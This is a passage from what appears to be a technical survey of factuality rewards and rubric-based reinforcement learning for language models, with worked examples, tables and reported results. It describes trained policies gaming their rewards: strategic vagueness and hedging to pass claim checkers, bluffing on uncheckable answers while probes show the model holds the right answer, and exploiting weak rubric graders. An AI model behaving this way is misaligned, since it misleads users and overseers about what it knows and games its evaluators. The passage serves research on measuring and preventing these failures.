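| "in the early nineteenth century" | 0.95 | 0.770 | 0.57 |
| "at an exciting time for botany" | no claim extracted | 0.762 | 0.60 |

The period scores highest under smoothed precision, while the empty phrase scores highest under the all-or-nothing reward. Being surer of the year would not change either ranking. Anyone born in 1812 was born in the early nineteenth century, so the period is at least as likely to be true as the year. Even a 90% chance of the year passing would bring smoothed precision only to 0.768. A reward that counts every supported claim equally gives no incentive to be exact, unless the checker is less likely to confirm vague claims.

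Binary RAR penalizes a wrong year less often, because a wrong year fails only if a retrieved passage contradicts it. If the year is wrong half the time and the passages give a birth year 40% of the time, the year goes uncontradicted 80% of the time, and the answer passes with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. If no passage mentions the birth, binary RAR does not penalize the guess.

The vague wording is the better answer when the policy can't reliably give the correct year, but these rewards favour it even when the policy can.

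### Ambiguous claims and hedges

An *ambiguous claim* is true on one reading and false on another. "Anna Keller discovered more than 300 plants" is true if it means she found them growing in the Caucasus, and false if it means she identified 300 new species. Suppose the checker takes the generous reading 80% of the time, and accepts the claim 95% of the time on that reading but only 5% of the time on the strict one. The claim then passes 77% of the time, just above the 76.2% needed for it to raise smoothed precision. The plain statement that she collected the plants would pass more often, so plain wording earns more reward when only the claim checker is used. A second reward term for overall quality could reverse this if its judge scored the grander wording higher.

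The model that extracts claims can handle a hedge such as "Keller may have been born in 1812" in three ways. If it keeps the hedge, almost nothing can refute the claim, and a lenient checker may accept it on weak evidence. If it removes the hedge, the claim is as likely to pass as one stated with certainty. If it skips the sentence as unverifiable, the hedge isn't penalized. In all three cases, the reward doesn't depend on whether the policy was actually unsure.

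### Vaguer answers and hedged captions after training

After Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a VeriScore reward, its answer in a side-by-side example was more superficial and general than that of the model trained on Binary RAR. They say a policy can exploit VeriScore by adding irrelevant facts, as in the previous section, or general statements that are trivially true. They did not count either kind, so it is unclear how common vagueness became. On ArenaHard, which uses a language model to rate chat answers, the model's score fell from 18.7 to 14.9 with VeriScore and to 17.9 with Binary RAR. Vagueness may have contributed to the fall with VeriScore, but so may padding.

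*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) directly measures hedging in a system that writes long image captions. The policy was Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open model that the researchers had first trained on two million captioned images. Gemini 3 Pro compared each new caption with a reference caption, listed the differences and checked each one against the image. The reward exceeded one half if the policy's caption had fewer or less serious errors than the reference.

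A caption can avoid errors under this scheme by committing to nothing. The instructions to Gemini therefore treat "red or orange" as an error if the image clearly shows red, but accept it if the image is unclear. When Gemini finds no differences at all, the caption gets a neutral reward, because full marks would make short and noncommittal captions look excellent. *ClaimDiff-RL* also multiplies the reward by a penalty for ambiguity:

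reward × exp(−0.1 × max(0, hedges − allowance))

A program counts hedges by matching phrases from a fixed list, including "possibly", "seems", "roughly", "hard to tell" and alternatives joined by "or". It allows one hedge per 90 words. A 250-word caption with seven hedges is therefore five over its limit of two. The penalty for those five multiplies the reward by 0.61, which would lower a reward of 0.70 to 0.42.

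The penalty cut hedges from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words. In a 250-word caption, that is a drop from about four hedges to two, the number the allowance permits. On 160 test images, hallucinations fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. These changes are small, and there is no sign that the policy replaced its hedges with false assertions, so many of the hedges were probably unnecessary.

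The phrase count doesn't distinguish necessary hedges from unnecessary ones. The penalty for five hedges in a caption is the same whether the photograph is blurred or sharp, and "about 300 plants" counts as a hedge even if nobody knows the exact number. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges that a policy may also learn hedges that aren't on the list of counted phrases.

### "I don't know" after Binary RAR

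Declining to answer is the safest response under Binary RAR, because "I don't know" contradicts no document and earns the full reward of 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the effect on two sets of short questions, PopQA, which covers often obscure subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They told Qwen3-8B to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain. The table combines their error rates with their accuracy figures for attempted questions.

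| Response | PopQA: before → after | GPQA: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% → 18.0% | 48.8% → 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% → 26.8% | 50.0% → 28.3% |
| "I don't know" | 8.4% → 55.2% | 1.2% → 27.5% |

When the model did attempt a PopQA question, it was right 22.3% of the time before training and 40.2% afterwards. On GPQA, its accuracy on attempted questions went up from 49.4% to 60.9%. About 95% of the extra refusals on PopQA replaced wrong answers, compared with about 78% if the model had declined at random. On GPQA, the share was 83%, compared with about 51% for random refusals. The model was therefore more likely to decline when it would have been wrong. The refusals also replaced some correct answers, but this did not reflect lost knowledge, since accuracy on both sets rose slightly when the model had to guess.

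The reward alone favors refusing over giving any uncertain answer. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 on average, and a refusal earns 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the surviving answers to the KL penalty, because the smallest change to the starting model that removes most errors is to keep the confident answers and replace the doubtful ones. The very short answers they saw at β = 0.001 fit this explanation, but they list the same value for their main 8-billion-parameter model, which did not collapse this way. Their rule for stopping training early may have mattered as much as β.

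### When a reward teaches bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a safe, uncheckable answer should win against a risky, checkable one. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. The model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a computer can test. This earns a reward r if the input works and nothing otherwise. The model can instead answer "correct", which is never checked and always earns b, even when the program is buggy and the answer is a bluff.

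If an attempt at a counterexample succeeds with probability p, it earns pr on average. In a GRPO group that contains both kinds of answer, with bluffs making up a share s of the group, a bluff's expected advantage is

(1 − s)(b − pr)

Training therefore pushes towards bluffing when b > pr and towards honest attempts when b < pr. One of the code models started with p = 0.735, so with r = 1, training would push it towards bluffing if b were greater than 0.735.

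Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule with small open models on code, school mathematics and logic puzzles that ask whether a fact follows from given rules. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in persistent bluffing. Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the models' attempts succeeded more often with practice. At pr/b = 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, honesty first fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four control runs, attempts were rewarded at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, so getting better at the puzzles could not increase the reward. All four of these runs collapsed into bluffing.

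In the code task, "correct" is the right answer for working programs, so learning to give that answer also pushes the model towards giving it for buggy ones. At pr/b = 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero before starting to recover. Raising the reward for counterexamples to pr/b = 3 avoided the fall, but the two code models then recognized only 45% and 52% of the working programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. At pr/b = 2, these figures stayed close to their starting values.

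The analysis gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being correct, attempting a question has a higher expected reward than declining when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or λ < p/(1 − p). The model for school mathematics was right 70.1% of the time, so a penalty above 2.34 should train it to answer "I don't know". Two runs with penalties well above that threshold did collapse into refusals, but one with a penalty slightly above it kept answering.

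In these terms, Binary RAR sets r and b equal, so pr/b is p and the rule favours refusal whenever the policy might be wrong. Giving "I don't know" a reward of 0.3 instead of 1 would favour answering at any p above 0.3. Similarly, if a birth year has a 50% chance of passing and a broader period has a 95% chance, a correct year would need 1.9 times the reward of a correct period for the two to have equal expected reward. This extends the analysis beyond its experiments, none of which involved claims in ordinary prose.

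### Telling honest uncertainty from evasion

A model that bluffs may still have the right answer available internally. Before training the models on the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell facts that followed from the rules from those that did not. In the ten models that later collapsed on the easier puzzles, the same probe still ranked a random pair, one of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time, even though the models gave the wrong verdict.

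Asking a model the same question many times can show whether a vague answer is evasive or honest, without access to the model's activations. If nine of ten biographies give 1812 and the tenth says "in the early nineteenth century", the tenth is evasive, but the same wording is honest if the years range from 1805 to 1820. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use this kind of consistency to estimate a model's own confidence. They call a model *faithfully calibrated* if its stated confidence matches that estimate, and *factually calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives the same false year every time and states it with certainty is faithfully but not factually calibrated.

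Liu and colleagues train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence and reward scores that match its consistency. Further reward terms for accuracy and factual calibration discourage confident errors. The model also predicts what share of its scores will match, and accurate predictions strengthen the training signal. If four of five scores match (0.8) and the model predicted 0.7, the squared error is 0.01 and training multiplies the faithfulness part of a positive advantage by 1.99. If it predicted 0.2, the multiplier is 1.64. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. A separate model turns the scores into phrases such as "probably", so a designer can change the style of hedging without retraining.

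### Rewarding accurate confidence scores

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, compare stated confidence with checked facts. Their policy writes a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A language model with access to web pages then rates the accuracy of each sentence, also from 0 to 10. With both numbers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a sentence with confidence c and accuracy f scores

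f·ln c + (1 − f)·ln(1 − c)

The reward rescales these scores, averages them over the sentences, and adds smaller terms for informativeness and format. Suppose a sentence has a 70% chance of being fully accurate (f = 1) and a 30% chance of being false (f = 0).

| Stated confidence | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
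| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

The honest confidence of 0.7 gives the highest expected score. In general, if a sentence is true with probability p, the expected score is highest when the stated confidence c satisfies p/c = (1 − p)/(1 − c), which means c = p. Exaggerating or understating confidence therefore lowers the expected score, provided the accuracy ratings are right.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way with GRPO. They compared methods by having each one score the same biographies, sentence by sentence. Before training, the rank correlation between the model's confidence and the sentences' accuracy was 0.01, and the average gap between the two was 24 points. Training raised the correlation to 0.65 and cut the gap to 4 points. A version that only imitated correctly scored examples reached a correlation of 0.56, but its gap was 26 points. The best earlier method,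 which compares several sampled answers, ranked the sentences about as well as the GRPO model but took roughly 20 times as long when models wrote and scored their own answers.

A single confidence score per sentence is still coarse. If a sentence gives the right birthplace and the wrong year, a reader can't tell from a confidence of 5 out of 10 which to doubt. The scoring rule also doesn't penalize a false sentence that carries low confidence, so the policy can keep its errors as long as it marks them as uncertain.

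The scoring rule also leaves an incentive to be vague. If a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, giving a year that is right half the time has an expected score of −0.69, while giving a period that is right 95% of the time has a higher expected score of −0.20. The reward therefore needs another part that favours exact answers, such as the informativeness term. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained models kept roughly the same answer length and accuracy as before, which is evidence against a large shift towards safe, general claims.

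### Leaving doubtful reasoning out of the answer

*Calibration-aware generation*, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, has the model label its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before it writes the final answer. The model can then explore a doubtful idea without repeating it to the user. This method uses claim checks to prepare training examples, with no reward during training:

1. A model answers a question after writing out its reasoning.
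2. VeriScore extracts the claims from each reasoning step and computes the share with support. Steps above a threshold get the label "reliable" and the others "unreliable". Sentences without checkable content get a third label.
3. GPT-5 revises the answer, keeping what rests on reliable steps and softening or removing what rests on unreliable ones.
4. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer.

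Smaller models then get a further round of training, in which a larger trained model guides their word choices.

Decision theory offers a justification for the threshold. If a correct statement adds u₁ to an answer's value and a false one subtracts u₂, a statement is worth including when its chance of being correct is at least u₂/(u₁ + u₂). If an error does three times as much harm as a correct statement does good, the threshold is 0.75. Under a precision reward, by contrast, the threshold depends on the rest of the answer, so a policy whose claims are mostly false can raise its reward by adding another claim that is probably false. In practice, *Only Say What You Know* chose its threshold by trying several values, and the share of supported claims in a step only roughly approximates the chance that the step is correct.

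The main experiments measured precision, and recall as the number of supported claims relative to an expected number, capped at 1. For Qwen3-8B, the averages over five sets of questions were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
| Declining when likely to be wrong | 32.5% | 32.1% | 30.2 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2 |
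| GRPO, Binary RAR | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8 |
| Calibration-aware training | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 |
| Calibration-aware training with guidance | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6 |

Declining scored poorly partly because the scoring gives 0 to any answer without a supported claim, even when declining is sensible. Because recall is capped, it also doesn't reflect all the lost detail. The calibration-aware model's final answers were 63% shorter than the original model's, but recall fell by less than three points. Since VeriScore both labelled the training data and measured the results, some of the gain may come from learning which claims VeriScore accepts.

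The labels affect the model's answers, which grew longer when the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" in the reasoning and shorter when they did the opposite. On biographies, the full method raised Qwen3-14B's combined score from 43.5 to 54.7. The score reached 48.1 without the labels and 46.5 with labels but unrevised answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the model both to judge its reasoning and to act on that judgement.

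## Grading against an itemized rubric

A claim checker judges only the statements that an answer contains. If the answer leaves out a warning that the question calls for, there is no claim to check, so the omission doesn't change the answer's factual precision. A rubric grader instead checks the answer against each item in a prewritten list of what a good answer to that question should do.

Rubric grading comes from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of rubric in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Holistic rubrics lead to one overall mark, analytic rubrics score several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics turn every criterion into a yes-or-no question. Most of the rewards below use atomic criteria.

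### One medical question and five criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical questions for *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). One asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

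Given the reference answer, GPT-4o wrote seven weighted criteria for this question, five of which are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose answer A calculates 780 mEq, calls the acidosis severe and recommends the full amount without a warning. Answer B also calculates 780 mEq, but recommends 150 mEq and explains why. It doesn't interpret the base deficit.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
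|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | not met | met |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 | met | not met |
| Recommends the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | met | not met |

The reward is

(sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

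Answer A gets (5 + 2 − 1)/16, or 0.375, and answer B gets 14/16, or 0.875. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as the weighted sum alone. Dividing that sum by the largest possible total makes scores from long and short rubrics comparable. An answer that met only the negative criterion would score slightly below zero, so a designer who wants a reward between 0 and 1 has to set negative scores to zero or rephrase the criterion.

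Gunjal and colleagues rephrase negative criteria as positive ones, such as avoiding misinformation, and divide by the sum of all weights. The rephrasing alone changes little in GRPO, because it adds the same constant to every answer's weighted sum. They also replace the weights with fixed values: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Answer A then scores 1.3/3.9, or 0.33, and answer B scores 3.6/3.9, or 0.92. The missing warning now lowers the score by 23% of the full reward instead of 6%.

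The example also shows why criteria should not overlap. Answer A loses points on three criteria for one mistake, recommending the full amount. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a template that instructs the model writing the rubric to avoid penalizing the same mistake more than once.

### What each grader can miss

VeriScore would probably find support for answer A's formula but skip the recommendation because it counts as advice. Answer A could therefore get a perfect score for factual precision even though it recommends more than five times the dose in the reference answer.

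Suppose answer B also states that sodium bicarbonate lowers blood sodium, when it tends to raise it. The reward stays at 0.875 because none of the criteria mentions sodium levels. A claim checker would have a good chance of catching the error, since it takes its claims from the answer. Rubric criteria come from the question, so they can penalize an omission but not an error that nobody thought to list. The reward for Baichuan-M3, described earlier, uses both kinds of grader.

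### How a model judges a criterion

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known set of medical rubrics. According to The Decoder, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria. The grading model receives a conversation and a single criterion, writes an explanation and returns "true" or "false". The grading instructions, which a revised version of *MEDIC* (2024) reproduces, require an answer to meet every part of a criterion, but the answer doesn't have to include the examples the criterion lists. If the criterion asks for side effects of iron tablets "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", an answer that mentions only cramps still passes.

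The grader's verdicts agree only moderately with physicians' verdicts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's verdicts with 6,200 physician grades and reports a macro-F1 of 0.71. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and would be 1 if GPT-4.1 always agreed with the physicians. Many responses were graded by more than one physician, and where those physicians disagree, no grader can match them all.

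Training a smaller model as the grader can reduce the compute needed for grading. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized grader that learns to reproduce the median verdict of several frontier models on each criterion. Using the median reduces the effect of a single model's error, but it can't remove an error that most of the models share.

### *Rubrics as Rewards*

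Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They combined the criteria in two ways. In *explicit aggregation*, the grader judges each criterion separately and a program applies the formula. In *implicit aggregation*, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

They compared these rewards with ratings from 1 to 10 that used no rubric, with or without a reference answer. Another baseline applied the same generic criteria to every prompt, and it did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Implicit aggregation did best, with relative improvements over the plain rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA result matters because HealthBench is graded with rubrics and might favour a model trained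 on them.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using implicit aggregation for all the rubrics.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating alone | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
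| Rating with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about eight points on its own, and together they added twelve. The physicians' criteria did no better than criteria a model derived from a good answer.

Having a rubric mattered more than its details. In another comparison, training with all criteria gave 37.2%, and keeping only the essential ones gave 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, but removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. That increase may be noise, because runs with apparently the same kind of rubric differed by more than a point.

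The best method here doesn't add up separate verdicts, so its success shows that spelling out the criteria helps a grader, but is weaker evidence for judging them one by one. A later section covers this comparison.

### Checklists for everyday instructions

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied the idea to 130,000 ordinary requests from chatbot users. They first had four small models answer each request, to get answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then turned the ways an answer could fail into a checklist of yes-or-no questions and weighted each from 0 to 100.

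The same large model graded the answers, giving each item a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. Viswanathan and colleagues sampled each score 25 times and took the average. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. The answer's overall score was the weighted average of its item scores.

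They trained with DPO instead of scoring answers during training. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each prompt, and they kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one checklist item. For comparison, they built two other sets of pairs, one with the same grader but no checklist and one with Skywork, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

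| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved all five scores. It led on the first three tests partly because they measure whether answers satisfy explicit constraints, which are what a checklist lists. On AlpacaEval's general chat questions, the reward model did much better.

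The third row is more surprising, because the large grader made the policy worse on every test when it had no checklist. One example suggests why. Asked to rate translations of "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, it gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, its scores were 95.2 and 0. (The accompanying program gave both answers 100, so programs don't always help.)

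Checklists were also worse than Skywork at predicting human preferences on a standard test, scoring 80.7% against 89.9% on difficult chat questions. A grader can therefore be less accurate overall and still produce better training pairs. Checklist quality mattered too, as the FollowBench score was 72.8 instead of 75.3 when checklists were written from the request alone, without the sample answers.

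Grading with 25 samples took about four days on eight H100 processors. Using five samples cut the time by more than half and kept most of the benefit, but results on the more ambiguous constraints got worse.

### Rubrics without a person for every prompt

Physicians can write criteria for a few thousand conversations, and researchers train models on them. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses 2,000 HealthBench prompts for training, with an average of 11.4 criteria each. For larger sets, a model has to write the criteria.

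Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, did this for about 110,000 prompts at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Their method has three stages:

1. A model writes criteria with a sample answer in view, following general principles such as testing only one thing per criterion.
2. The researchers collect criteria from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a model merges duplicates and resolves conflicts.
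3. A model compares two of the best answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about how efficiently the code handles unusual inputs.

The last stage matters because a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on the advantages in GRPO. Li and colleagues report that even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averaged about 0.6 on the finished rubrics, so models still have room to improve on them.

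When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on medical prompts, rubrics written by a single model with a plain prompt gave a HealthBench score of 60.9. Each added stage raised the score by one to three points, to a final 66.2. Including negative criteria lowered it to 63.2, which they attribute to graders' low accuracy on such criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had found that negative criteria made no difference. Together, the results suggest that a penalty written by a model helps little unless the grader can reliably tell when it applies.

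The grader's size also mattered. On 940 criteria, a grader with 7 billion parameters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 with people, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Graders with 30 to 235 billion parameters reached 0.74 to 0.80. But training with the 30-billion-parameter grader gave a HealthBench score of 62.3, about four points lower than training with the larger ones, so graders with similar agreement on a sample of criteria may not provide equally useful rewards.

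A model can also learn to write better rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses pairs of reports that people have compared. The model earns a reward if the preferred report scores higher than the other under its rubric.

### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written in advance reflects what its writer expected answers to look like, but the policy's answers change during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, another adds an unnecessary detail about solubility, and both get full marks.

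Their method compares an answer from the current policy with one from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into new weighted criteria. The method makes eight comparisons per prompt, removes duplicate criteria, and adds the remaining eight or so to the human-written ones before updating the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues also derive a bound on the harm from missing criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete set of criteria, but the rubric contains only some of them. The error in the expected policy gradient, which is the direction of the update, is then at most

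G × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

where G is the root-mean-square size of the gradient of an answer's log-probability. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so the missing criteria can't change any answer's reward by more than their total weight. Adding a missing criterion therefore tightens the bound. The argument assumes that the criteria already in the rubric have the right weights and verdicts, and it offers no protection if the new criterion is a bad one.

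Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with human-written rubrics alone raised its score on held-out expert rubrics from 33.6 to 39.2, and training with added criteria raised it to 41.5. Most of the apparent improvement on AlpacaEval probably comes from longer answers. The win rate rose from 30.0% before training to 46.4% with the human-written rubrics and 55.0% with added criteria, but the length-corrected win rates were 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%.

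Rubrics written by people also did better than rubrics written by o3-mini on seven of nine measures in this study. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found that rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer did worse than rubrics written by physicians.

### Research reports and *DR Tulu*

Research reports pose a further problem because the model writing the rubric may not know the facts a good report should contain. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) train a policy based on Qwen3-8B to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. To address this problem, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question before training and writes a set of criteria that stays in use throughout training.

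At each training step, GPT-4.1 also reads all the policy's answers to a question and what the policy found while searching. It then adds positive criteria for new strengths and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word. A program removes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps a fixed number of the rest, choosing those whose scores vary most. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, can give half credit for a criterion.

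Reinforcement learning raised the policy's scores on four sets of research questions by 6 to 16 points. Its HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 52.8. Its final average was 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research, although two of OpenAI's four scores came from samples of only 100 questions. Much of the policy's ability came from an earlier stage of imitating GPT-5, which had raised its HealthBench score from 5.9 to 38.1.

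The changing criteria added at most two points to the average, compared with keeping the initial ones. In a separate test of 500 steps, initial criteria based on searches gave an average of 56.7, criteria written without a search gave 55.6, and a single general rubric gave 54.8, almost the same as before training (54.7). Nearly all of these early gains came from one set of science questions, so they are little evidence of whether searching helps in other fields.

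Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from. After 1,000 steps, the average gain was 4.4 points instead of 5.7. The policy can therefore improve without a stronger model to grade it, at least after it has been trained to imitate GPT-5.

### Results in 2026 and in released models

Li and colleagues trained the raw version of Qwen3-14B in several ways and got some of the highest scores reported in 2026. In one of these, "imitation", they trained the model on whichever of six GPT-5.1 answers scored highest on the rubric.

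| Model | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | GPQA-Diamond | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Qwen3-14B | 22.8 | 50.3 | 38.8 | 5.2 |
| Official chat version, without reasoning | 46.7 | 70.2 | 51.1 | 21.0 |
| Imitation | 44.4 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 34.9 |
| Rubric reward | 66.2 | 79.5 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Imitation, then rubric reward | 69.3 | 83.2 | 58.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 85.7 | 72.5 |

The rubric reward alone accounts for most of the improvement, which extends to GPQA-Diamond, a test that isn't graded with rubrics. The small model beats GPT-5 on HealthBench but trails it by 27 points on GPQA-Diamond, so its lead doesn't carry over to science questions. Stronger models wrote both the rubrics used to train it and the answers it imitated.

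Other results from 2026 are more modest or harder to interpret. *RubricsTree* (2026) turns expert-curated yes-or-no criteria for health assistants into a GRPO reward, and reports relative gains of 40% to 67% for Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with the smallest model gaining most. In *Autorubric* (2026), a training run costing about $12 in grading raised the number of answers that met every criterion from 21 to 30 out of 81, while the answers became a third shorter. The result comes from the best of ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts, so it probably overstates the improvement.

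Even a short rubric can give GRPO more to learn from than a single pass-or-fail test. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had experts at the investment company Vanguard grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria and combined these with a measure of search success. The combined reward differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward.

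Developers also report using rubric rewards for models they have released, including Baichuan-M3 and DR Tulu, whose training data and code are also public. The Chinese company StepFun trained its research agent in a similar way. According to the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), a strong model scored reports against their rubrics, and StepFun trained a smaller grader on those scores because grading every criterion with a large model would have taken dozens of calls per report. StepFun found that rubric quality often affected agreement with experts more than grader strength did. It also dropped half credit, which DR Tulu keeps, so that the agent could not earn reward by partly meeting many criteria.

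## How trained models exploit rubrics

A rubric score can rise during training without the answers getting better. The grader may credit criteria that an answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important, so that even an accurate grader gives a poor answer a high score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

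Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel's scores did not affect the reward. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the training grader, so any difference in scores came from how the graders applied the criteria.

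When grading the untrained policy's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors favoured the policy.

### The exploitation rate

The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader accepts it now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint. Suppose a rubric has four criteria:

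| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, step 200 | Training grader, step 225 | Panel, step 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | not met | met | all three accept |
| B | 3 | not met | met | all three reject |
| C | 2 | not met | met | two reject, one accepts |
| D | 4 | met | met | all three reject |

The new credit is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, and the panel unanimously rejects only B, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. C doesn't count as exploitation because one panel member accepts it, and D is left out because its credit isn't new.

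With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a larger policy did not prevent the increase.

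Training with the weak grader still improved the medical policy. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. The paper reports that the policy lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores give about a fifth. With the strong grader, the score reached 31.9 and stayed close to that.

The exploitation rate covers only new credit, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's score is undeserved. The rate can rise just because real improvement slows. Even then, the policy's wording varies between checkpoints, so some verdicts on borderline criteria keep flipping, and a weak grader often gets those wrong.

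The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders' judgments with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, had 80, and GPT-4o-mini had 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure the strong grader is about as good as the panel, so some of the exploitation measured in its runs may come from the panel's mistakes.

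### Three kinds of grading error

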